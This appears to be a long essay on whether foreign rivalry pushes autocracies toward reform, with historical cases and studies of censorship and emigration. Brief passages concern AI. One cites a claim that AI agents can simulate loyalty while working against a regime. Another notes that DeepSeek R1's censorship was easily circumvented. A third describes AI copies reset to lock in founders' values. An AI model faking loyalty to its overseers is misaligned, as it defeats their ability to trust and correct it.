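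In *Danger all Along*, Åsblad (2022) examined how the world's autocracies responded between 1960 and 2009 when neighbouring states built up their armed forces. Autocracies with institutions through which the dictator shared power with other leading figures tended to respond by strengthening their own state, for instance its tax collection and bureaucracy. Without such institutions, the dictator's colleagues had reason to fear that he would use a stronger state against them, and he had reason to fear competent officials. Regime insiders brought about more than two-thirds of dictators' non-constitutional exits from power between 1946 and 2008, according to figures from the political scientist Milan Svolik that Åsblad cites.

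An autocrat might refuse to educate his people for the same reason he refuses railways, because educated people organise more easily. *Education and military rivalry* (Aghion, Jaravel and colleagues, 2019) uses data on European countries over 150 years and on a larger group of countries since the Second World War. Military threats were associated with more investment in education, and the response was stronger in democracies, although democratic institutions were otherwise associated with less investment. These are correlations, but in both studies foreign threats had the least effect where the fewest people shared power, so the regimes that most need an external check may respond to it least.

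### If AI made rulers very secure

The ruler in the model can only accept or reject a single reform. Real rulers choose among many, and some reforms raise output without loosening political control. Acemoglu and Robinson mention in a footnote that rulers will always adopt these, but they build the model around reforms that do loosen control. The model therefore doesn't cover their own account of Japan, where the government industrialised and tightened its central control at the same time. A foreign threat may thus lead a ruler to pursue growth without giving his subjects more freedom.

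AI could give rulers more reforms of this kind. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites research on facial recognition in which firms with government surveillance contracts increased their total software production by 48.6%. The ruler had no reason to hold innovation back in this case, because the state got better surveillance while the industry that supplied it grew, though this example covers only one industry.

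AI might also change μ and γ. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper, describes a hypothetical regime that stores a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and keeps replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. Such a regime would have a very high μ. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes how AI sharply reduces the cost and labour of mass surveillance. A ruler who could locate new opponents quickly would not have to spread his soldiers over all twelve provinces after a reform, so γ would be lower. In the example, when μ = 0.3, the ruler accepts the reform once γ falls from 2 to 1.6.

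A ruler whom AI had made secure enough would adopt productive technology because it was profitable, even without foreign pressure. In the past, foreign threats could help a ruler's subjects as well as strengthen their country, because the factories and schools he needed for defence also produced people who could challenge him. If AI broke that connection, foreign rivals might push a regime to become richer and better armed without making it easier to remove.

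Very secure rulers may be less keen on progress than the model predicts, because it assumes that reform costs nothing and that the ruler cares only about his income. A real ruler with no enemies and plenty of money might not take the trouble to reform, or might forbid a technology on religious grounds. Partial security could also make things worse, since a ruler whose μ rose from 0.1 to 0.3 would stop reforming.

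*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) disputes that AI will make autocrats secure. Autonomous AI agents can break the law or work against the regime, and they can only simulate loyalty to a party or nation. If AI also puts many people out of work, the regime will face more discontented citizens. On this view, advanced AI is an innovation with a high γ, so autocrats would have good reason to keep it out unless they were more afraid of a foreign rival that had it.

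## Defensive modernization and what it changed

Defensive modernization is reform that rulers undertake in order to survive against stronger foreign rivals. It usually begins when a country loses a war or sees that a rival's weapons could defeat it. The rulers buy some of these weapons and hire foreigners to drill their troops. They then discover that a foreign-style army depends on many other reforms. Soldiers who serve all year need regular pay, which requires a reliable tax, and collecting the tax requires a land survey and honest collectors. Officers have to read maps, so the country needs schools. A hostile supplier can stop selling guns, so the country also needs its own foundries, and eventually mines, railways and courts that enforce contracts.

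Rulers could stop modernizing at any point, and many did. Some ran out of money, and others could have paid for further reform only by taking money from the nobles or officials who kept them in power.

Successful reform can increase a regime's capacity, meaning its ability to tax, recruit and enforce orders throughout its territory. It can also change the regime's policies, for instance by freeing serfs, or transfer power to different people under different rules. Greater capacity usually makes a regime harder to remove, so a foreign threat that increases only capacity tends to entrench the regime further.

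### How war built some European states and ruined others

From about 1400, cannon could bring down medieval walls within hours. Italian engineers responded with low fortresses of earth and brick, which were enormously expensive. Rulers also began to keep and drill soldiers all year. Austria's army grew from about 9,000 soldiers in 1550 to 253,000 in 1780.

*State Capacity and Military Conflict* (Gennaioli and Voth, 2015) argues that these changes altered what rulers had to gain from collecting taxes. When money mattered little in battle, a poor ruler had a fair chance of beating a rich one, and a full treasury mainly made its owner worth attacking. Once victory depended on money, rulers who could centralise taxation easily had good reason to do so. In the model, rulers who would first have to fight their own nobles, province by province, give up on centralising because they have little hope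 of catching up.

They collected 374 European battles from between 1500 and 1800, and their main estimates use 257 of them. Increasing the richer side's revenue advantage by one standard deviation raised its chance of winning from 54.5% to 62.8%. The estimated effect of money is larger after 1650 than before, as the theory requires. But only 38 of the battles in that comparison took place before 1650, and the difference between the two estimates is well within the margin of error.

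The tax figures diverge more clearly. Between 1500 and the 1780s, revenue per head rose from 1.5 to 15.5 days of an urban worker's wages in England and fell from 1.7 to 1.5 in the Ottoman Empire. Gennaioli and Voth call a state divided if it was large, ethnically mixed or assembled from many earlier states. In a typical half-century after 1650, the tax burden fell in a third of divided states and an eighth of cohesive ones. In Poland, where reforms needed the unanimous consent of the nobles' assembly, revenue was half of England's in 1500 and a twentieth in 1780.

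Across 53 observations of states in different periods, a one-standard-deviation rise in the military value of money was associated with 2.4 more days' wages in tax, compared with an average of 7.4. The response was much stronger in cohesive states. Gennaioli and Voth present this as a check on whether the correlations fit their theory. It can't establish cause, but it is evidence against the idea that war makes every state stronger.

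### Japan's guns before 1853

Japan is the standard example of a country that foreigners shocked into modernizing. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun*, draws on the work of Japanese historians to show that guns were common there throughout the period before that shock. Jared Diamond's claim that Japan had almost given them up is therefore false. Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, had made much the same claim in a 1979 book.

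In 1687 villagers in the Matsumoto domain owned more than 1,000 guns, against 200 in the hands of its warriors. The 955 households on Shiiba mountain had 436 in 1745 and 586 in 1836. Farmers shot the boars and deer that ate their crops. They rarely shot at their lords, because the two sides had an informal understanding that neither would use guns against the other. After the great exception, the Amakusa uprising of 1637–38, the shogunate's new lord gave the surviving rebels their confiscated guns back. (Samurai Archives, a wiki on Japanese history, adds that surveys in the early nineteenth century turned up many more guns that villagers had never registered.)

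Japan kept making guns but stopped improving them. Its gunsmiths made matchlocks, which are fired with a burning cord, for more than three centuries while Western armies moved on to newer designs, according to *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a text from Japan's transport and tourism ministry (MLIT). The shogunate, the military government of the Tokugawa family, restricted production in the seventeenth century. MLIT's *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan* describes how the lord of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to learn the trade and then opened a hidden gun works.

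Historians disagree about whether the long peace or deliberate policy held the technology back. lupusyonderboy (2021), in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, quotes Alexander Astroth, who thinks the shogunate ended innovation on purpose. On either account the lack of a foreign enemy mattered, because a government that expected an invasion could hardly have risked keeping its own lords' weapons out of date.

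### Why Japan united and China came apart

Before 1850 an emperor and a single bureaucracy governed China. Japan was hardly one state, since the shogun directly ruled only about 15% of the country and some 260 lords ran the rest with their own armies, taxes and laws. Then Western fleets arrived, and within a few decades Japan had a strong central government while China's was losing control of its provinces.

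Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng (2018), in *Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence*, attribute the reversal to the size of the two countries and the directions from which enemies could come. China's main danger had always been the northern steppe. After the Opium War of 1839–42, it also faced European navies on the coast and Russian pressure on its land frontier.

Their model represents a country as a line. A foreign threat strikes at one end or both, and the damage fades as it spreads inland. A government builds military and administrative capacity at a base, and that capacity also weakens with distance. If a long enough stretch goes unprotected, its people rebel and the government falls. The country can have one government, or two that each tax half of it.

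In their example "Japan" has a length of 2 and "China" a length of 18, after its eighteen provinces. Each unit of length yields 10 in tax. A government pays a fixed cost of 10 plus one tenth of the square of its capacity. Let T be the threat and L the length of the country. If the threat is T at both ends, a single government needs a capacity of

T + 4L − 4.8,

because it must reach both frontiers from the middle. Two governments, each with a base near its own frontier, need only T − 1.6 apiece, and so does a single government with an enemy on one side. The table applies these formulas. It shows the revenue left after defence, and a negative number means collapse.

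| Country | Threat | One government | Two governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 20 on one side | 136 | 46 and 80 |
| China | 20 on both sides | −590 | 46 each |
| Japan | None | 10 | 0 each |
| Japan | 5 on both sides | 3 | −1 each |

A united China does best when its enemies are all on one side, and a second front ruins it. Japan can stay divided only in peacetime, because once it has enemies, its two halves can't each pay for their own government and defence, though together they can pay for one of each. Even smaller countries may have too little revenue to survive under any arrangement, which is consistent with what happened to Korea, Vietnam and the sultanate of Sulu.

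Reform requires some capacity everywhere, since officials have to survey the land, suppress bandits and override people who stand to lose. The single Japanese government already has this capacity because its defences cover the whole country, so any reform that increases income is worthwhile. Each of the two Chinese governments has left the interior almost ungoverned. With a threat of 20 on both sides, each would have to raise its capacity from 18.4 to 43.6 to carry out reform. Reform would be worthwhile only if it increased income from 10 to more than 27, and officials could reasonably disagree about whether it would.

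Chinese officials disagreed about how to respond to foreign rivals. From 1861 the Qing dynasty built arsenals, shipyards and language schools in what it called self-strengthening, but it left land, taxation and mass education largely alone. Conservatives called the reformers traitors. In 1874 senior statesmen argued over whether to defend the coast or Inner Asia first. The country's first working railway, 14.5 kilometres long, was torn up in 1877 after local unrest.

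The Taiping Rebellion, which began in 1850, forced the Qing court to let provincial leaders raise armies and collect their own sales tax, and these leaders kept much of their independence after the rebels lost. Japan's victory over China in 1895 convinced many more officials to support reform. The sweeping changes the court announced in 1901 included provincial assemblies, which helped overthrow it ten years later.

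Japan's reformers met resistance too. Western ships had bombarded the domains of Satsuma and Choshu in the 1860s, and in 1868 the two domains helped overthrow the shogunate under a slogan about expelling the barbarians. Once in power, they copied Western institutions. They turned the domains into prefectures, and between 1871 and 1873 they introduced a national currency, a land tax, public schools and conscription. Some peasants believed a rumour that the government was drawing people's blood and sending it to foreigners down the telegraph wires. As many as 100,000 farmers joined a single revolt. The government crushed the revolts and executed their leaders, but it also cut the land tax from 3% to 2.5% of the land's value.

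Koyama and colleagues chose their numbers to make the contrast clear, so the example illustrates their explanation but does not test it. Other differences between the two countries may also have mattered. Japan's leaders on both sides of the civil war came from the same class of samurai administrators, whereas mistrust was growing between China's Manchu court and the Han majority. The model also cannot predict who would unite Japan. The shogun had his own plans for centralisation, and his enemies attacked partly because they feared he would succeed.

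Foreign pressure changed who ruled Japan, but the new rulers were a small group of men from a few domains. *Why Nations Fail*, by Acemoglu and Robinson, presents this change as the start of inclusive institutions, which open power and economic opportunity to broad groups. The historian Peer Vries calls this view extremely naive. In a review of Vries's book, Koyama (2020) suggests that Acemoglu and Robinson must mean only that the new regime was more inclusive than the shogunate. The new regime was more inclusive, since it abolished the hereditary classes and sent commoners to school. But when Japan held its first parliamentary election, in 1890, only about 1% of the population could vote, and the armed forces answered to the emperor.

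### Prussia, Russia, the Ottoman Empire and the Soviet Union

Elsewhere, too, rulers conceded new policies far more readily than power:

| Case | Capacity | Policy | Who ruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prussia after 1806 | Conscript army, better-trained officers | End of serfdom, elected town councils | Same king and dynasty, with no constitution until the revolution of 1848 |
| Russia after 1856 | Railways, trained army reserves | Serfs freed, jury trials, local councils | Same dynasty, with no parliament until 1906 |
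| Ottoman Empire after 1839 | New ministries and army, but heavy foreign debt | Legal equality for non-Muslims | Same dynasty, with a parliament in 1877–78 and then none until 1908 |
| Qing China after 1861 | Stronger provinces, weaker centre | Little broad reform until 1901 | Same dynasty until 1912, then generals and warlords |
| Japan after 1868 | National taxes, army and schools | End of hereditary classes | New ruling group, with a weak parliament from 1890 |
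| Soviet Union after 1985 | Central control collapsed | Freer press, arms cuts, some private business | Contested elections in 1989, end of Communist rule in 1991 |

Napoleon destroyed Prussia's army in October 1806 and took about half its territory the next year. The officers who rebuilt the army thought that peasants would fight harder for a country in which they had a stake, which strengthened the case for freeing them. In May 1815, with Napoleon back in France, King Frederick William III promised his subjects a constitution. Napoleon lost at Waterloo a month later, and the king never kept the promise, which suggests that rulers may abandon concessions they made under threat once the threat has passed.

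Russia's defeat in the Crimean War exposed a problem with an army of serfs. Other powers kept their peacetime armies small by sending trained men home and recalling them for war, but Russian officials were reluctant to send thousands of trained soldiers back to landlords who owned them. Alexander II freed the serfs in 1861 and introduced general conscription in 1874, but he would not accept a national parliament. His grandson accepted one only after losing another war to Japan and facing a revolution in 1905.

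The Ottoman reforms, which were meant to keep foreigners out, stalled for lack of money. The janissaries had helped to depose Selim III in 1807. In 1826 Sultan Mahmud II turned his artillery on them and cleared the way for a new army. That army lost badly in 1839 to the troops of his own governor in Egypt, who had modernized faster. The government then promised fair taxes and secure property, the start of a reform programme called the Tanzimat ("reorganisation"). It also borrowed heavily in Europe. It defaulted in 1875, and from 1881 foreign creditors collected several of its taxes directly.

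The Soviet Union is the hardest case to interpret. Mazarr, Dale-Huang and Sargent (2024), in *The Emerging Competitive Paradigm*, count it among the great powers that could not adapt to a new era, which for the Soviets was the information-based stage of industry. Soviet generals had noticed the change, and Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov warned in 1984 that electronics were transforming conventional weapons. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that economic decline and the cost of military competition left Soviet leaders with few attractive alternatives to retreat. Robert English replies that the same decline allowed several responses, and that Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers chose retreat because of ideas they had formed over decades, partly through contact with the West.

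Gorbachev began in 1985 with familiar remedies for the Soviet economy, such as more investment in machinery and a campaign against alcohol. He turned to political reform when these disappointed him and officials obstructed bolder measures. Foreign rivalry is therefore a much better explanation for why Soviet leaders wanted a stronger economy than for why they allowed contested elections. North Korea's economic position in the 1990s was far worse, and its rulers allowed no such elections.

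### Whether competition frees people

*Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* describes the usual theory that military rivalry leads rulers and society into a kind of contract, in which they pool resources for protection against a common enemy. A ruler who needs his subjects' money might have to offer them a say in government in return.

*Warfare, Fiscal Gridlock, and State Formation during Europe's Military Revolution* (Cox, Dincecco and Onorato, 2025) examines what rulers offered in 101 territories across nine western European monarchies. In all of them, a parliament originally had to approve taxes, but the monarch decided how to spend the revenue. Parliaments were reluctant to pay for wars they could not control, and this deadlock became dangerous as war became more expensive. To end it, either the monarch could take over taxation or parliament could take over spending.

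By 1789 the monarch had taken both powers in more than half of the territories, and parliament had taken both in about 10%. The rest, mostly on the edges of their monarchies, still divided them. Cox and colleagues used 10,841 yearly observations from 80 territories to compare places whose monarch had fought major foreign wars throughout the previous decade with places whose monarch had fought none. The yearly chance of a serious attempt to reduce parliament's power over taxes was 3.6 percentage points higher where the monarch had been at war. If the chance in peacetime were zero, that would mean a 31% chance of at least one attempt over ten years. The count includes failed attempts that provoked a tax rebellion.

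Monarchs had the advantage because they could act alone and take on one territory at a time, while parliament's defenders had to organise. Parliaments won control of spending only after force had weakened the monarch, as in the Dutch revolt against Spain and England's Glorious Revolution. But even absolute monarchs, in all but one case, gave regional assemblies or towns control of some spending in exchange for war money.

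The minority also mattered more than its size suggests, since it included England, which became one of the strongest powers in Europe. A parliament that controls spending can reassure taxpayers in a way that a king can't. Yet the monarchies did not simply copy this arrangement. Parliaments in France, Belgium, Sweden and Denmark gained control of the budget in the first half of the nineteenth century, and each needed a revolution to do so.

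Cox and colleagues expect even less political change where no parliament existed. The Ottoman sultan already controlled both taxes and spending, so his costly early modern wars enlarged the state without raising the question of who should control it.

The kingdom of Qin in ancient China is an extreme example. In the fourth century BC it was one of several Warring States and had lost land to its neighbour Wei. From 356 BC its minister Shang Yang registered households and made neighbours answer for one another's crimes. He rewarded soldiers with rank for the enemy heads they brought back, and put appointed officials in charge of districts. The reforms allowed commoners to rise and noblemen to fall, but nobody could refuse the king. In 221 BC Qin defeated the last of its rivals.

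The political scientist Victoria Tin-bor Hui compares the two regions in *War and State Formation in Ancient China and Early Modern Europe* (2005). She attributes Qin's conquests to ruthless diplomacy and reforms of this kind. European kings more often relied on mercenaries, loans and the sale of offices, which weakened their states in the long run. Gennaioli and Voth cite her book but write that frequent war in early China did not go with highly capable, centralised states. That is difficult to reconcile with Qin, which had built such a state before it ruled the rest of China. Qin was the harshest autocracy among the competing states, and its victory ended the military competition that had favoured it.

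### China's chips under export controls

China's present rulers are again trying to catch up with foreign rivals in a technology that has military uses. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The Chinese government had already subsidised its chip industry for years, and in May 2024 it set up a third national investment fund with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion.

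The results so far are mixed. Jensen Huang, the head of the American chip designer Nvidia, said in October 2025 that its share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. American restrictions caused much of the fall, but Beijing was also discouraging its companies from buying the weaker chips that Washington still allowed. Domestic supply was limited. An American export official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In January 2026 Washington agreed to consider sales of a more powerful Nvidia chip, the H200, capped at half the volume sold to American customers.

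China must make its own tools before it can make the most advanced chips, just as the arsenals of the 1860s had to make tools before weapons. The chips need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells, and it has never been allowed to ship them to China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype, though it had not yet produced a working chip.

The effort has brought some concessions to business. The government began a harsh campaign against technology companies in 2020, but in February 2025 President Xi Jinping met technology founders, including Jack Ma of Alibaba, and a law to protect private firms took effect that May. Citizens have gained no comparable say in government. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, lowered China's score from 15 out of 100 in 2017 to 9 in 2025.

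Mazarr and colleagues ask whether closed, centrally planned systems like China's will be able to compete in the coming era, or whether open societies will keep their advantage. If closed systems can compete, China's rulers don't need to loosen their control to keep up. Even if they can't, the rulers may prefer falling behind to the risks of reform. In a speech to officials soon after he became party leader in 2012, Xi said the Soviet Union collapsed because its party had lost faith in its ideology and control of its army.

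## Comparison with freer and richer countries

The American economist Bryan Caplan agrees with Xi that the Soviet Communists fell because they lost faith, though he welcomes their fall. He wrote the chapter on totalitarianism in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). He defines totalitarian regimes as those that try to remake human nature and therefore control the economy, the media and much of private life. He asks why the main ones didn't last longer.

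### Caplan's dilemma

Caplan attributes the fall of these regimes to new leaders rather than to poverty. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping, who won the power struggle after Mao's death, in effect returned farming to private hands.

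Caplan argues that the most important reason successors softened was probably that they could compare their country with others. News that people elsewhere were richer and happier leaked in, and senior officials were especially likely to see this for themselves. A regime can prevent these comparisons by cutting off contact, as North Korea and Communist Albania did. But totalitarian countries have trouble innovating, and one that also stops borrowing foreign ideas will fall behind until its neighbours can remove its rulers at little risk. Rulers therefore must choose between exposing their successors to the outside world and falling behind their rivals.

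The argument has five premises, and three of them depend on other countries:

| Premise | Does it need other countries? |
|---|---|
| Totalitarian rule is safe while its leaders are committed to it | No |
| Leaders die, and their successors may be less committed | No |
| Successors lose their commitment when they see a better life abroad | Yes, freer and richer ones |
| A country that shuts itself off learns too slowly | Yes, ones with ideas worth borrowing |
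| A country that falls far behind loses its independence | Yes, stronger ones that are willing to act |

If every country were totalitarian, as in George Orwell's novel *1984*, officials who travelled abroad would find the same misery everywhere. Each regime would only have to keep pace with other stagnant ones. Caplan thinks secession would be the greater danger to such a world, because any new country might liberalise and make the rest look bad.

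Ordinary dictatorships face a much weaker version of the dilemma. Many offer their people a reasonable standard of living, so a trip abroad is only mildly demoralising.

Caplan has since given another reason why successors soften, one that doesn't involve foreigners. In Bet On It's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, he argues that revolutions bring bloodthirsty true believers to the top, while an established regime attracts cautious careerists who are slightly squeamish about killing. After two generations, the careerists vastly outnumber the believers. Both explanations could be true, but if the later one explains most of the softening, a totalitarian regime would tend to soften even without a freer country for comparison.

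### What Soviet officials saw abroad

Several of the men who changed the Soviet Union had seen the West. Alexander Yakovlev, who became Gorbachev's main adviser on openness, had studied at Columbia University and spent ten years as ambassador to Canada. Gorbachev toured western Europe in the 1970s and wrote in his memoirs that he came home wondering why Soviet people lived worse. Boris Yeltsin visited a Houston supermarket in September 1989 and later wrote that the full shelves made him despair for his country.

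These stories are weaker evidence than they seem. Yakovlev wrote books attacking the United States for years after studying there. Yeltsin had already broken with the party leadership when he went to Houston. Andrei Gromyko lived in Washington and New York for most of the 1940s and was later an unbending foreign minister for 28 years. Pol Pot, who studied in Paris, and Kim Jong Un, who went to school in Switzerland, are clear counterexamples from other countries.

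Officials could also know that the West was ahead and see no reason to act. A former Soviet diplomat, writing in Russia in Global Affairs, recalls that by January 1986 his colleague Oleg Grinevsky no longer believed the Soviet system was winning, but still thought reform was a mistake. Grinevsky told him then that a society with such modest demands could have carried on for a long time, and that "lagging behind does not necessarily spell utter failure".

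A leader who notices that other countries do better may still be willing to use force to stay in power. In a 2010 post on Econlib, Caplan imagines Stalin in Gorbachev's place. He thinks Stalin would have murdered the active dissidents and then, gradually, everyone who had ever visited the West, and would have kept power. Stalin would also have lost many of the people who understood foreign technology, which is the other half of the dilemma. Nobody can test Caplan's scenario, and he concedes that the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc amounts to roughly one observation. The evidence on how ordinary citizens respond to such comparisons is much better.

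### Western television in East Germany

East Germany is where foreign television should have been most able to undermine a regime. Viewers shared a language with the West German broadcasters, and 85% to 90% of East Germans regularly tuned in. But the signal hardly reached the Dresden district in the south-east, and *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) used this gap to measure how the programmes affected viewers' opinions.

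The data came from a once-secret survey of 3,564 people in eight districts, mostly teenagers and young adults. An East German youth research institute conducted it between November 1988 and February 1989, using unmarked forms and a sealed urn so that people would answer honestly. In the Dresden district, 64% of respondents never watched Western television, compared with 2% elsewhere.

A simple comparison of viewers with non-viewers would be misleading, because people who disliked the regime may have been keener to watch. Kern and Hainmueller therefore compared places. In its simplest form, their estimate is

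effect of watching = (average support elsewhere − average support in Dresden) ÷ (share watching elsewhere − share watching in Dresden).

About 32% of respondents in Dresden watched at least occasionally, compared with about 98% elsewhere, a difference of 66 percentage points, or 0.66. If support for the regime were 0.14 points higher outside Dresden, watching would have raised support by 0.14 ÷ 0.66, or about 0.21 points. This figure applies to people who watched if they had a signal and didn't otherwise.

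Kern and Hainmueller found that Western television raised support for the East German regime, contrary to what most scholars had assumed. After adjusting for characteristics such as age and parents' occupation, the increase was 0.19 to 0.26 points on a four-point scale. Viewers felt closer to East Germany, agreed more with how its rulers used power, and were more convinced of Marxism-Leninism.

The most likely reason is that they watched for fun. Access raised satisfaction with leisure by about 0.40 points on a five-point scale. It may also have made West Germany less attractive, because West German news covered unemployment and drug abuse. That effect was less than half as large and not quite statistically significant.

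The regime slowly came to the same conclusion. In 1961 its youth squads had torn down aerials that pointed west. In the 1980s the town of Weissenberg put up an illegal satellite dish, and local party officials begged the authorities to leave it alone. The officials wrote that residents were more content and had withdrawn all their applications to emigrate. In August 1988 the Politburo legalised almost all private dishes.

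The comparison would fail if people in Dresden had some other reason to be unhappy. Kern and Hainmueller found the district similar to the others in housing, pollution, jobs and its 1946 vote, and an earlier survey that included a second area with poor reception gave the same result. They can't show that older people reacted the same way, and the survey wasn't designed to study senior officials.

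The extra support did not save the regime, which fell within a year of the survey. In a later article, excerpted in The Monkey Cage (2011), Kern also found no support for the idea that Western news helped the 1989 protests spread by showing people that others were marching. He matched counties that had reception with counties that did not.

Meeting Westerners may have mattered more than watching them on television, because visitors could answer questions about things like wages and rent. In 1972 East Germany agreed to make visits from the West easier, but the rules remained stricter in some districts than in others. The districts with fewer restrictions received more visitors, saw more protest during the transition to democracy, and gave the Communists fewer votes.

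### Uncensored internet for students in Beijing

*The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018) describes an experiment in China that randomly assigned access to foreign news. In November 2015, Chen and Yang recruited 1,807 students at two universities in Beijing. Of these, 331 already used software to get around the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. Chen and Yang randomly chose 963 of the other 1,476 to receive free use of such software for 18 months.

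Most of these students ignored foreign news. Only 55% of those given access alone activated the software, whereas 86% of the students who won a free account with a Chinese video service activated the account. Fewer than 5% of the software's active users regularly visited foreign news sites.

Chen and Yang also encouraged 650 of the students with access to read foreign news. Two months of newsletters about blocked sites had no effect. They then gave the students four quizzes, each paying $2.50 for an answer that could be found on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition. Students who had activated the software began reading the site for an average of 5.6 minutes a week and continued after the payments ended. During the fiftieth anniversary of the Cultural Revolution in May 2016, about two months after the last quiz, they spent about nine minutes on the site, compared with about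 two for students who had only received access, according to the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019).

By April 2017 the encouraged students had changed their minds about a good deal:

- Their trust in the central government was 1.58 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10.
- They expected China's economy to grow by 5.92% that year, about 0.9 percentage points less than other students did.
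- They were 13.5 percentage points more likely to plan on applying to a foreign graduate school, compared with 21.1% among the others.
- They were no more likely to report having joined a protest.

About a quarter of the original sample had dropped out by then, at similar rates in all groups. The reading made the students too optimistic about American growth, so it did not make them more accurate about everything.

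Fear doesn't explain the students' initial lack of interest very well, because a few dollars overcame it. Chen and Yang think the students underestimated what they could learn from foreign news. Yang, who grew up in China, points out that the students had never known an internet without the blocks.

The news also spread slowly. If one student read about a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know of it. Chen and Yang put this figure into a simple model and found that censorship could survive even if many more students had access. But if every student also received the encouragement, enough would start reading for the news to reach the whole student population.

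### Who looks, and what they see

Caplan's argument is about future leaders, so neither study refutes it. But both are evidence against the more popular idea that a regime is in danger once its people can see other countries. The East Germans watched Western television every evening and became slightly happier with their own government, and most of the Chinese students never read foreign news.

Officials may respond differently because their work forces them to pay attention. A diplomat or trade negotiator has to read foreign newspapers, much as the students had to read one to win the quiz. Officials can also act on what they learn. A disillusioned Politburo member can change policy, whereas the students who lost trust in their government mainly planned to leave.

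Foreign news may have less effect on China's elite, however. The Beijing students who used the software before the experiment came from richer and better-connected families. Among the rest, foreign news changed opinions much less if a student's parents belonged to the Communist Party. Chen and Yang suggest that such families may already have had other sources of information. If so, part of China's elite has known for years what the censors hide and has stayed loyal anyway, perhaps because it benefits from the system.

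Comparison with democracies also puts pressure on a regime only while those democracies are visibly well run. In an experiment by Huang and Yeh (2017), cited in a footnote to Chen and Yang's article, Chinese readers of selected foreign articles about other countries sometimes came to think more highly of China. The officials Caplan describes were comparing Soviet shops with Western ones in the 1970s and 1980s. A Chinese official who visits a rich democracy today may notice higher wages but also slower trains.

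### Foreign technology without foreign politics

Soviet institutions tried to separate useful foreign knowledge from dangerous knowledge by restricting access to some of it. The CIA's *Eroding the Soviet Culture* describes an aircraft design bureau whose staff believed its exact location was a military secret. An American magazine then printed a map of the site, and many employees laughed at it before senior officials moved the issue to a restricted reading room.

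The Great Firewall also blocks useful material, including Google Scholar, a search engine for research papers. Chen and Yang presume that the government tolerated software for bypassing it because many businesses needed a global connection.

AI can separate useful foreign knowledge from forbidden political topics much more finely, because a chatbot can explain a foreign chip design but decline to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. Chinese rules have required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" since 2023. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers should check that a model refuses at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones.

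In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that was among the best in the world at mathematics and programming. Promptfoo, an American firm that tests AI systems, gave R1 1,360 prompts on subjects that are sensitive in China, and it refused about 85% of them. The censorship was easy to get round, and because anyone could download the model, the American company Perplexity soon published an uncensored version.

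In 2026 the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu reported that Chinese models refused questions about Chinese politics more often than foreign models did, and that their answers were shorter and less accurate. Users who get a refusal at least know that something is missing, but a student who was never curious enough to visit a blocked website is unlikely to check a smooth, incomplete answer.

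AI can also censor what people write. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked database of about 133,000 examples, apparently meant to help a language model flag sensitive Chinese posts. The examples included complaints about rural poverty and corrupt police, which a list of banned words would easily miss.

A regime may not even need to send its engineers abroad. The Hoover Institution, an American think tank, found in 2025 that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had studied and worked only in China. They still learned from foreign research, which they could read at home.

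A regime can probably import most of the technology while keeping most of the politics from the general public. This doesn't solve Caplan's problem, because he thinks the public was never the main danger. The Soviet Union kept its people in fear after Stalin by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. Somebody has to decide what the filter hides, and the country's leaders need to know how strong their rivals are. If they relied on filtered reports, they would risk mistakes like Stalin's in 1941, when he ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade.

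More capable AI could remove the need for human successors. *AGI and Lock-in* describes an institution that refers its most important decisions to a fresh copy of an AI system with the founders' values. Its other AI systems could study everything a rival published, and regular resets would erase any doubts they picked up, which was impossible with Soviet officials who had visited Houston. The institution could also keep its AI systems away from ideas that might change their values, though it would then learn less. All of this depends on solving the alignment problem. Until then, a regime that wants to keep up with its rivals still needs people who know what the outside world is like, and some of them will be candidates for its top jobs.

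## Emigration and competition for people and capital

The Beijing students who lost trust in their government were more likely to plan a move abroad, but no more likely to protest. In *Exit, Voice, and the State*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1978) calls leaving "exit" and staying to try to change things "voice". Hirschman himself left Berlin in 1933. Heins (2020) quotes his later suggestion that the theory may have come from a repressed sense of guilt, since each person who fled weakened the Jewish community that remained in Germany.

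Emigration can both weaken a regime and protect it. When an engineer leaves, the government loses her taxes and whatever it spent on her training, and her leaving embarrasses rulers who say that life is better at home. But her departure also removes someone who might have organised a strike. Whether the regime gains or loses overall depends on who leaves and on whether the rulers can choose who leaves.

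### Governments competing for residents

In 1778 the French statesman Turgot wrote to a friend that he hoped America would improve the governments of Europe, because Europe's rulers would have to be just if people could escape there from bad ones. The economist Charles Tiebout formalized this kind of competition in 1956, with American suburbs in mind. Residents have little reason to tell a tax collector honestly how much they value parks or police, but they reveal it when they choose a town. With enough towns, each person can find one whose taxes and services suit him. Later writers added that a badly run town would lose residents and have to improve.

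Tiebout stated his assumptions openly, and they fit countries much less well than suburbs:

| Tiebout's assumption | People choosing between countries |
|---|---|
| People can move freely | Most autocracies restrict departure, and nearly all states restrict entry |
| They know what each community offers | Censors hide some of it |
| There are many communities | There are about 200 states, and only a few would admit any given migrant |
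| Jobs tie nobody down, because everyone lives on dividends | Most adults need work, usually in a language they speak |
| One community's services don't affect its neighbours | Wars and pollution cross borders |
| Each community has an ideal size | Rulers may care more about who lives there than how many |
| Communities below that size try to attract residents | Rulers may prefer a smaller, more loyal population |

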